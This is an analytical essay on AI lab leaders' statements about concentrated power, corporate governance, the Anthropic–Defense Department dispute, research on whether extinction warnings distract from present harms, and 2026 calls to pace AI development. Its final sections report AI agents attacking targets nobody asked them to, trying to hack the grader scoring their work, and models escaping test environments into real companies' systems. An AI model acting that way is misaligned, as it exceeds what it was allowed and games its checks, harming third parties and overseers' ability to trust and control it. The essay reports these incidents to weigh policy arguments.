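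In 2015 the proposed remedy for a rival's power was to start another lab, and Altman still prefers competition. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he feared a handful of companies or people would control AI. He thought fear of losing control of AI could help bring this about, because frightened people would say, "We should trade off a lot of liberty for safety." Wheatley took this as a thinly veiled reference to Amodei in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

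Altman's argument has some merit. When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview that April, it gave some of the world's largest companies months of access that their smaller competitors didn't have. But OpenAI also keeps its most powerful models closed, although it released two open-weight models in 2025. In a statement of its principles, OpenAI writes that it can imagine periods when it would have to trade off some empowerment. The two companies differ less on whether to make that trade-off than Altman's remark implies.

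### Amodei's ranking of dangerous actors

Among lab leaders, Amodei gives the most detailed account of concentrated power, in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He worries about people and organizations that have the most access to AI, start with the most political power, or have a history of repression. He lists four groups in order of severity: the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, other undemocratic countries with large data centers, and AI companies.

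He admits the last group is "somewhat awkward" for the head of an AI company to discuss. AI companies control data centers, train the best models and know the most about using them, and some reach a large part of the public every day. He suggests these companies could use their products to "brainwash" users. He ranks them last because they lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, and because much of what they would need to do to seize power would be illegal or very suspicious.

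If access to AI were the only criterion, the companies would rank first. Their low rank depends on the assumption that police, courts and armies can still stop a company that misbehaves, but Amodei expects AI to make some of those forces easier to evade. A company could also gain power by working closely with a government, a possibility partly hidden by his division into four separate groups, though he says this relationship needs limits.

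Ranking China first fits Anthropic's long campaign for chip controls. Commercial interest does not explain the second-ranked group well, because that group includes the US government, which was an Anthropic customer at the time.

His remedies are strongest for China's rulers, weaker for democracies and weakest for AI companies. He wants a complete ban on selling chips, chip-making tools and data centers to China's rulers. For democracies, he calls mass domestic surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" and would support new civil liberties laws, or even a constitutional amendment. For companies, he writes that "there may also be value" in public promises not to stockpile military hardware, let one person use huge amounts of computing power without accountability, or manipulate public opinion through their products.

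The promise about computing power addresses a real danger. Someone planning to seize power has always needed many helpers, some of whom might refuse. An executive who could secretly run millions of copies of a capable model would need far fewer. But a promise restrains that executive only if somebody else can see how the company uses its computers and has the authority to intervene. Amodei says corporate governance designed to protect shareholders probably isn't good enough, but he doesn't specify who should have that authority.

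Quartz described the essay as a warning "delivered from a podium built out of venture capital". Amodei has acknowledged part of the problem. In February, Fortune (2026) quoted him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that had happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". The concentration was partly deliberate, since he had raised billions of dollars to build one of the companies involved.

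### Fortunes

Amodei treats wealth as a separate route to power. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of the American economy, which would be about $600 billion today. Musk already had roughly $700 billion when Amodei wrote. If AI progresses as Amodei expects, he thinks AI companies, chip makers and businesses that use AI could together be worth about $30 trillion, and some people could have fortunes well into the trillions.

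His concern is political as well as economic. Governments need people to work and pay taxes, which gives ordinary citizens some influence over them. If AI does most of the work, citizens could lose that influence, and a few rich people could effectively decide policy. Income support would help people pay their bills but wouldn't restore their power to strike.

Amodei proposes progressive taxes, possibly aimed at AI companies, and more philanthropy. He and Anthropic's other founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. That would be a large sacrifice, but it wouldn't necessarily reduce their influence. Someone who gave away 80% of a trillion dollars would keep $200 billion and normally choose where the other $800 billion went. He writes that the people who profit most from AI should be willing to give away "both their wealth and their power", but the pledge covers only wealth. Ten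 months later Anthropic went public with its founders holding just over half the votes.

### The home government

In his June 2026 essay, Amodei focuses on the power of the state. He fears that a government could use a drone army that never refuses an illegal order, or an AI that pieces together every citizen's private life from data already for sale. He proposes that courts or a legal review panel be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that the government never use such weapons against Americans. He also wants Congress to stop agencies from buying personal data in bulk to get around privacy law, and he wants anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government to have access to AI at least as good as the government's.

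The last proposal would also create a lot of demand for AI, though Amodei doesn't say who would pay. The others would bring Anthropic no obvious revenue and might annoy a large customer.

His next two paragraphs are about companies. He cites the East India Company, which acquired an army and ruled territory, and writes that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI. He offers regulation as one answer and refers readers to his plan for testing models. But that plan would let the government block a model only for technical dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so a regulator couldn't use it to stop a company from influencing an election with a safe, well-tested model.

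### The dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic had by then suffered for opposing the government on surveillance and weapons. In July 2025 the Defense Department had awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, and had awarded similar contracts to Google, OpenAI and xAI. Early in 2026 the department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, and on February 26 Amodei publicly refused to drop them.

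The next day President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would label the company a supply-chain risk, a measure the government normally reserves for foreign suppliers. Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's actions, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

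The $200 million contract was a minor loss. Even if the department had spent the full amount in one year, it would have been less than 2% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was about $14 billion in February. The label was a much bigger threat, because companies that supply the military might have had to stop using Claude. Anthropic told the court it could lose billions of dollars in 2026. Officials had threatened to use the label before Amodei refused, so he knew about the risk.

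Anthropic also gained from the dispute. Within days, Claude topped Apple's US chart of free apps, and the company's revenue kept growing very fast. But whether an act is a costly signal depends on what the company could expect to lose when it acted, and Amodei couldn't have counted on so much public sympathy. Of the decisions that lab leaders present as sacrifices, this is one of the hardest to explain as strategy.

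It is evidence of a fairly narrow conviction, because Amodei didn't object to autonomous weapons in principle. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that he argued current models weren't reliable enough to control them, and that he said in a CBS interview that month that democracies might eventually need them if their enemies used them first.

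Defense officials argued that a private company shouldn't decide how an elected government uses a legal tool. Their argument is also about concentrated power, and Anthropic's refusal did give its executives a say over military policy. Amodei's June proposals partly address this objection, because Congress would write the limits instead of a supplier setting them by contract.

OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. Altman said it included protections against domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force. After heavy criticism, he admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI revised it. If the terms matched Anthropic's limits, OpenAI got similar protections without the punishment. Critics doubted that they did, because the agreement relied heavily on existing law, which Amodei argued allows too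 much surveillance.

### Which people stay in control

By late 2026 lab leaders were also discussing power held by AI itself. On November 30 Altman and Brockman published the OpenAI memo *People must remain in control of the future*. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. They warn that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

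They propose that labs agree to limit how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a lab would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They would measure progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next word a one-in-ten chance would score 10.

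Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the memo leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary with the same title as the memo, calls the memo "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is a little harsh, since Altman and Brockman tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. But they give no number and name no enforcer, so OpenAI hasn't committed itself to much.

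Even a strict version would do little about concentrated power among people, because it would limit the gap between AI and humanity rather than the gap between people who own AI and people who don't. One lab could buy all the others and own every permitted model without any lab breaking the limit. Altman and Brockman's answer is competition, which they say "helps prevent a concentration of power". OpenAI is one of the largest competitors, so it wouldn't have to give anything up.

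### The argument over handing decisions to AI

Five days before the memo, Mills reported in Axios that many people inside Anthropic thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. Her sources were anonymous, but she also listed public remarks by Amodei. In February he had told the *New York Times* that people would want AI to take over where lives or safety were at stake. In 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to human scientists. In *Machines of Loving Grace* he had described a possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources to people based on what they judge worth rewarding.

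Executives at competing labs had already objected to such ideas without naming Anthropic. Wang, Meta's AI chief, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman wanted people "to have the agency over the future" and had been saying so since the start of the month, according to Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'*.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (quoted in Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). He thought it would be "a terrible idea" to hand governing to AI, but his view was mixed on tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he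 also suggested limits on AI that builds more AI.

That distinction fits most of the remarks Mills collected. A self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anyone, and Amodei had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The passage about distributing resources is harder to reconcile with his denial, because deciding who gets what is a large part of what governments do. He had offered it as one possibility, not a recommendation. Still, The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that his reply didn't address his earlier remarks.

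Amodei accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". He said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Suleyman agreed with him about the slogans. Amodei had a commercial stake in the argument too. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares fell below their opening-day price on the day he replied (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*).

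Each company's position suits its products. OpenAI has a huge consumer business and benefits if people think AI makes individuals more powerful. Anthropic earns most of its money from companies that want AI to finish work with little supervision, so its sales would suffer if customers became generally wary of handing tasks to AI. But Altman was already writing about individual empowerment in 2015, before he had a product, which is some evidence that he believes what he says.

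The executives mostly argued about power between people and machines, and said much less about who would own the machines. If hospitals and ministries let Claude make their decisions, Anthropic would gain influence over those decisions because it trains Claude. OpenAI or Meta would gain the same kind of influence if people followed their models' advice, even if a person always gave the final approval.

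### Remedies for corporate power

Governments can do more to restrain companies than ask for promises, and the labs have supported some stronger measures when those measures would have weakened someone else.

Antitrust law, which limits monopolies and agreements that harm competition, is the clearest case. In 2025 OpenAI complained to European competition officials about the power of large technology companies such as Google, and xAI sued Apple and OpenAI. Anthropic, by contrast, opposed an antitrust remedy that threatened its own funding. After winning a monopoly case against Google over internet search, the US Justice Department proposed in late 2024 that Google be forced to sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic. Anthropic argued that this would harm it and help its larger competitors, and the department dropped the idea in March 2025. Anthropic may well have been right,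 because a start-up that loses a rich investor can become a weaker competitor. But the decision also let Google keep a share in one of the few companies able to challenge its AI.

Limits on partnerships with cloud and chip companies would affect the labs even more. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a staff study of Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. It found that the labs had agreed to spend much of the invested money on their investors' cloud services, and that some investors had gained rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. Later that year Microsoft and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Such deals may be the only way for a young lab to get enough chips, but they tie the most advanced AI to a few giant companies.

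| Remedy | What it could change | What the labs have supported |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust action | Break up or restrain a dominant company | OpenAI and xAI have sought it against others; Anthropic opposed the forced sale of Google's stake |
| Limits on cloud and chip partnerships | Reduce large investors' hold over labs | No frontier lab appears to have endorsed them |
| Public ownership | Give citizens part of the profits, and control if they have enough votes | OpenAI and Anthropic have suggested ways for citizens to own shares, but not public control |
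| Outside control of boards | Let people other than founders and investors choose directors | Anthropic and OpenAI have created their own bodies; neither appears to want directors chosen by the public |
| Higher taxes on great wealth | Reduce the largest fortunes | Amodei supports them in principle; OpenAI has suggested higher taxes on top earners' capital gains |

### The trust and the foundation

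Anthropic's main internal check is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. Amodei presents it as an example of the accountability AI companies need, and thinks the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. The trust can protect Anthropic's mission from impatient investors, but it is less certain whether it could restrain the founders.

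Under the rules Anthropic described in 2023, a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. The AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman pointed out in 2024 that the company hadn't said how large that majority had to be, and argued that the trust might be powerless in practice. The trustees also choose their own successors, so the public has no vote. The founders hold a majority of the votes in the listed company, which makes it harder for outside shareholders to weaken the trust but also gives more power to the people the trust is supposed to watch.

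OpenAI originally relied on a nonprofit that controlled the whole company. In late 2024 it proposed ending that arrangement, which it said made raising money harder. Former employees, law professors and others objected in April 2025 in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. They quoted Altman's 2017 statement that OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders".

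OpenAI wanted a simpler structure so it could compete with well-funded rivals. The signatories answered that OpenAI, unlike those rivals, had a legal duty to put the public first. Their letter, as The Decoder reports it, said the existing arrangement was meant to put the mission ahead of investors, even if investors disliked it. Fortune reported that OpenAI needed to complete the change by the end of the year to receive all of a $40 billion investment led by SoftBank. OpenAI was therefore asking to loosen an outside check when keeping it could have reduced that investment.

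The critics won a partial victory. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its nonprofit would stay in control, and the final arrangement that October gave the renamed OpenAI Foundation about 26% of the company and the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safety conditions before allowing the restructuring. But most of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, so they would often be supervising themselves.

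OpenAI's history also shows that formal authority over a company may not be enough to control it. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board used its legal power to dismiss Altman. Nearly all employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

Meta and Alphabet don't have a comparable body. Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold about half the votes at Alphabet.

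## Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Some critics think that warnings about extinction help AI companies avoid rules on the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and fake images. In June 2023, a few weeks after the statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. That same year, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the industry, wrote in *Scientific American* that reports from corporate AI labs "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios".

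The charge of distraction is almost the reverse of the charge of regulatory capture through strict rules. A company that wanted to burden its rivals would want a demanding law soon, while one that wanted to distract lawmakers would be happy for them to spend years debating machines that don't exist yet. The distraction claim has four linked steps, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Step | Evidence that can test it |
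|---|---|
| Company leaders stress future catastrophe | What they say and publish |
| Attention is limited, so people who worry about catastrophe worry less about present harms | Experiments on individuals |
| Newspapers, lawmakers and funders therefore neglect present harms | Counts of articles, speeches, hearings and grants |
| Companies escape rules on present harms | The fate of particular laws, and the arguments companies use against them |

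The leaders stressed catastrophe in 2023 and 2026, but in 2025 most of them talked about China instead. Wilfley and colleagues' word counts show that talk of safety did not replace an older concern about ethics at OpenAI.

### The tobacco comparison

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin nonprofit, has made one of the fullest cases against the companies. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, its head of journalism, Kayser-Bril (2026), compares them with cigarette makers. In December 1953, American tobacco executives met in New York to discuss the evidence that smoking was harmful. They decided to ask for more research instead of attacking the findings directly, and other industries later copied them. Kayser-Bril argues that AI executives do something new by pointing to enormous future dangers, whereas even the nuclear industry always played its risks down. In his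 view, this makes present dangers look small and suggests that only the companies can control the technology.

Kayser-Bril's main example is the European Union. In early 2023, politicians negotiating the AI Act were discussing discrimination, deepfakes and polluted information. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the words of the extinction statement in a speech, and moments later praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had accepted in the United States. He writes that she pushed to weaken much of the act a few months afterward.

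The speech is a good example of a politician moving straight from talk of extinction to voluntary rules. The rest of the timeline is weaker evidence that such talk crowds out present harms. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 with rules on present harms, including discrimination in hiring. When the Commission proposed delaying and loosening those rules in November 2025, more than two years after the speech, it argued for simpler rules and a more competitive Europe. OpenAI's earlier lobbying against a high-risk label for GPT-3 is closer to what the tobacco companies did.

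Kayser-Bril thinks it more likely that executives noticed how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they conspired. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) says that AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but thinks extreme positions weaken the governance of AI.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, made a similar complaint to the Associated Press in September 2026 (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News). "Once again we're talking about existential risk", she said, while other safety risks that exist today get lower priority. She pointed out that armed forces already use AI to kill people. In her view, Silicon Valley is more comfortable discussing unproven threats than the environmental effects of data centers, hacking incidents, mass surveillance or war.

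Shoker has seen one of these companies from the inside, but the companies' behavior supports her complaint more on some of the harms she lists than on others. Amodei risked a great deal of Anthropic's business over surveillance and autonomous weapons that year, and people who fear loss of control often cite the hacking incidents as evidence. Her complaint is stronger on the environment. OpenAI had asked for exemptions from environmental review in 2025, though it justified them by competition with China, not by the danger of extinction. The companies' replies to the Associated Press didn't really answer her. Anthropic said it had called for regulation for years, and OpenAI mentioned a recent pause in training its most advanced models.

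### Three experiments on the public

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about catastrophe makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one, so the total was 10,800 people.

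Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, about either existential risks, immediate risks or benefits of AI, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

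The table shows how far the ratings of people who read about existential risk differed from those of the control group. The number in parentheses is the p-value, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually treat a result as statistically significant if this value is below 0.05.

| Rating | February | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28 (below 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
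| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18 (below 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading about extinction raised concern about catastrophe by roughly a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. It didn't consistently lower concern about present harms, and in February it raised that concern too. People in every group in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so.

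The drop of 0.42 in May narrowly missed significance. If it were real, it would mean that reading about extinction made people see present harms as less important, as the critics predict. The June experiment didn't reproduce it, although it had more participants and asked each of them to rate every statement instead of one chosen at random. But all the June participants were American, so an effect among Britons remains possible.

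The experiments are good evidence that talk of catastrophe doesn't distract individuals from present harms, at least in the short run. They can't show what happens inside institutions. A person can worry more about one risk without worrying less about another, but a committee with six hearings to hold has only four left for everything else if it devotes two to extinction. A foundation with $10 million faces the same constraint. Two senators who each rate bias and extinction at 8 out of 10 may still choose to hold the hearing on extinction because it will attract more cameras. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, also think the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

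The experiment's timing also limits its findings, because even the control group had lived through a year of headlines about extinction. Participants read only a few paragraphs, once. If the earlier headlines had already changed people's priorities, five more might have made little difference.

### The philosophers' reply

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, restate the distraction claim as a formal argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

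- It increases hype and investment.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they ask to regulate themselves.
- It helps companies steer public discussion toward the future.
- It leads politicians to write laws about future AI.

The second premise is that if talk of existential risk does these things, it distracts from present harms.

They then ask whether each effect exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, because it attracted investors and alarmed other people at the same time. Executives had plenty of political influence before anyone discussed extinction, and those in tobacco and energy usually used it to play risks down. Governor Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed SB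 1047, the bill about catastrophe. President Biden's executive order covered bias, fraud and lost jobs.

Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the claim that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms is largely unsupported, though they accept that there may be some trade-offs. One of them, Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI.

They are right that critics have offered little causal evidence. The weakest step in their own argument is inferring from the laws politicians passed that talk of catastrophe displaced little. Suppose California would have passed 20 laws on present harms if nobody had mentioned extinction, and passed 15 instead. Newsom would still have had many bills to sign, even though talk of catastrophe had displaced five. To rule this out, one would need to compare California with a similar place where people talked less about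 catastrophe. SB 1047 is also an ambiguous example, since legislators had already spent months on the bill when Newsom vetoed it.

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Alexander (2026) discusses a version of this claim in which each inch of newspaper coverage about extinction displaces an inch about plagiarism or water use. He rejects it, along with theories of hype and regulatory capture, partly because researchers outside the companies are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but sincerity doesn't change how much newspaper space the warnings take up.

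### What newspapers cover

News coverage of AI's negative effects focuses much more on social and legal harms than on existential risk. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) analyzed 16,312 English-language articles about these effects, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Social harms such as job losses and political manipulation appeared in 50.6% of the articles, and legal problems such as discrimination and lost privacy in 32.9%. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% and environmental damage in 1.86%.

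Extinction therefore received nearly four times as many articles as the environment, which gives Shoker's complaint some support. The gap was widest at right-leaning outlets, where existential risk appeared in 9.1% of articles and environmental damage in 0.7%. But low coverage of the environment doesn't show that extinction displaced it, because the totals combine almost three years and can't show whether one subject rose as the other fell. A language model also did most of the sorting and made a fair number of mistakes.

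Two other studies compare coverage before and after ChatGPT's release. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found language about danger in 37.7% of articles before the release and 44.8% afterward. Journalists also more often mentioned "AI risks" without saying which ones. This vagueness could itself be a problem, because a reader who learns only that AI is dangerous doesn't know which rules to ask for.

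Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024), in *Setting the AI Agenda*, classified 74 opinion articles about AI from leading Swedish newspapers up to October 2023. They found 31 mainly about short-term risks, 11 about long-term or existential risks and 32 that didn't make risk a central point. Both kinds of warning became more common after ChatGPT, but articles about short-term risks increased more. Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, industry authors wrote one on their own and two with academics, and politicians wrote none. In Sweden, at least, company executives were not the main people warning about extinction. (One of the researchers had co-written an article in the sample arguing that scare stories about AI hide the real problems, so a colleague classified it.)

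### What lawmakers discuss

Parliaments are spending a larger share of their time on AI, which weakens the idea that its dangers compete for a fixed amount of attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) examined speeches in 33 parliaments. AI's share of substantive speech rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026, and the share of AI speech connected to work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speech about AI and work therefore tripled, from about 0.19% of substantive speech to 0.57%, over a period that began and ended with prominent warnings of catastrophe. Some of it was about skills and productivity, so it can't all count as attention to harm.

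American states show a clearer preference for present problems. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) compares reports from AI committees in 18 states with research literature on AI risks.

| Risk | Share of state reports | Share of research literature |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 61% | 63% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 59% |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 44% | 41% |
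| Environmental harm | 16% | 38% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 0% | 48% |

None of these committees mentioned rogue AI, so fear of it probably did not dominate their thinking. They did neglect some present harms, especially to the environment, and often treated risks superficially. But they wrote more about the benefits of AI, which they discussed in more depth than the risks across the sectors Migineishvili and colleagues compared. In agriculture, they named no risks.

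Promised benefits also featured heavily in the US Senate's "Oversight of AI" hearings of 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied all six, in which 21 people testified for about 15 hours. She is very critical of the industry's influence and thinks the hearings neglected present harms, but she blames the ideas that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it and that American companies embody national values. Stuart Russell, one of the best-known academics warning about extinction, told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. Two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, both present concerns. Leach interprets what people said and doesn't count minutes, so her study can't measure how much time each subject took from the others.

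The strongest evidence that fear of extinction has drawn institutional resources comes from outside these hearings. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists Britain's 2023 summit, SB 1047 and more than $600 million for the Future of Life Institute. Officials who organize a summit on extreme risks can't spend the same weeks on biased hiring software. The money is harder to interpret because it came from the cryptocurrency founder Vitalik Buterin, who might never have given it to research on bias. Three months after the summit, a House of Lords committee called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

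### How companies resist rules on present harms

The last step in the distraction claim has the least support. When companies fight rules on present harms, they mostly talk about cost, innovation and China, and Birhane and colleagues recorded similar arguments. Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in 2024 and postponed it the next year, after businesses complained that it would be expensive and hard to comply with.

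Safety language can still help a company argue for voluntary standards, as Yew and Judge warn and as von der Leyen's speech suggests. But the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws would have done much more to help a company escape rules on present harms, because it threatened state laws on both discrimination and deepfakes. Supporters of the ban argued mainly that fifty sets of rules would slow the country in its race with China. Amodei, who talked about catastrophe more than any other lab leader that year, opposed the ban.

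## The 2026 calls to slow down as a test of motive

In autumn 2026 the heads of several frontier labs asked for limits on how fast they could improve their own products. The episode is useful for judging motives because they said what they would give up, and because employees, critics and the government responded publicly. It is also hard to interpret, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, an election was close, and the labs' models had recently broken into other organizations' computers.

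### From a resignation to a proposed law

On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Amodei responded, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

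On September 12, four days after the resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that labs had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, though he didn't want them to stop training. He proposed that each lab admit embedded evaluators, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes China. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting evaluators. Altman agreed with the essay within hours, and Hassabis and Musk backed its direction, according to VandeHei and Allen. Altman called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that OpenAI would admit them too, in a post reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026).

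The campaign then moved to governments. On September 23 Altman attended a meeting of the UN Security Council on AI. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News described the two chief executives as unusually united and said they presented alarming scenarios in their essays, posts and speeches to the United Nations. On September 29 the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House and agreed to police themselves. Amodei later wrote that this White House Accord on Super Intelligence supported steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

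Anthropic listed its shares on November 19. On November 30 Amodei published a second essay, which outlined five principles for a federal law:

- Developers would have to assess the risks of their models.
- The models would have to undergo testing and auditing.
- Every frontier lab would have to admit embedded evaluators.
- A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds better versions of itself without human guidance.
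- The law would also pace the frontier more generally, so that safety work could keep up with new abilities.

The speed limit, the most specific of these, would make a lab wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen. Amodei also suggested that the government should be able to block training or a release. He wanted federal law to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This was a clear retreat from the preemption in the bill Anthropic drafted in October.

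Other leaders spoke up at about the same time. Altman and Brockman published their memo on keeping people in control. Hassabis endorsed British prime minister Andy Burnham's call for a global pact to ensure that humans always control AI. Suleyman said in an interview that there was "no path forward without regulation".

### Whether the danger had changed

Amodei gave two reasons for his new position. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. He was also alarmed by an incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models and data.

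In Amodei's account, a large group of agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The agents also tried to hack the grader, the system scoring their work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the incident on August 26, more than two weeks before his essay.

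The incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months (March to September 2027), a more capable group of agents with similar motives could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That was a forecast about models that didn't exist yet. The incident shows that agents can pursue a goal in ways their developers didn't intend, but it is much weaker evidence of how soon they could do so on that scale.

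Several companies had similar accidents. Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed during the summer that models had escaped from tests and entered real computer systems. Meta and Google later confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*. Meta's case is especially helpful for judging motives because VandeHei and Allen don't list its leaders among the executives who supported Amodei in September. A company that wasn't campaigning for a slowdown had little reason to invent an accident that supported one.

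The accidents point to more than one remedy, though. Anthropic's own review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. It also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Better test design would have prevented some of the harm without a slowdown. Better alignment might take longer, which is Amodei's argument for pacing.

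He had rejected a slowdown in 2023 because he thought researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception and cyberattacks, so studying their dangers seemed to him like learning about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought current models offered plenty to study, and that an extra year or two before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. This is a coherent reason for changing his mind, even if the earlier models weren't harmless.

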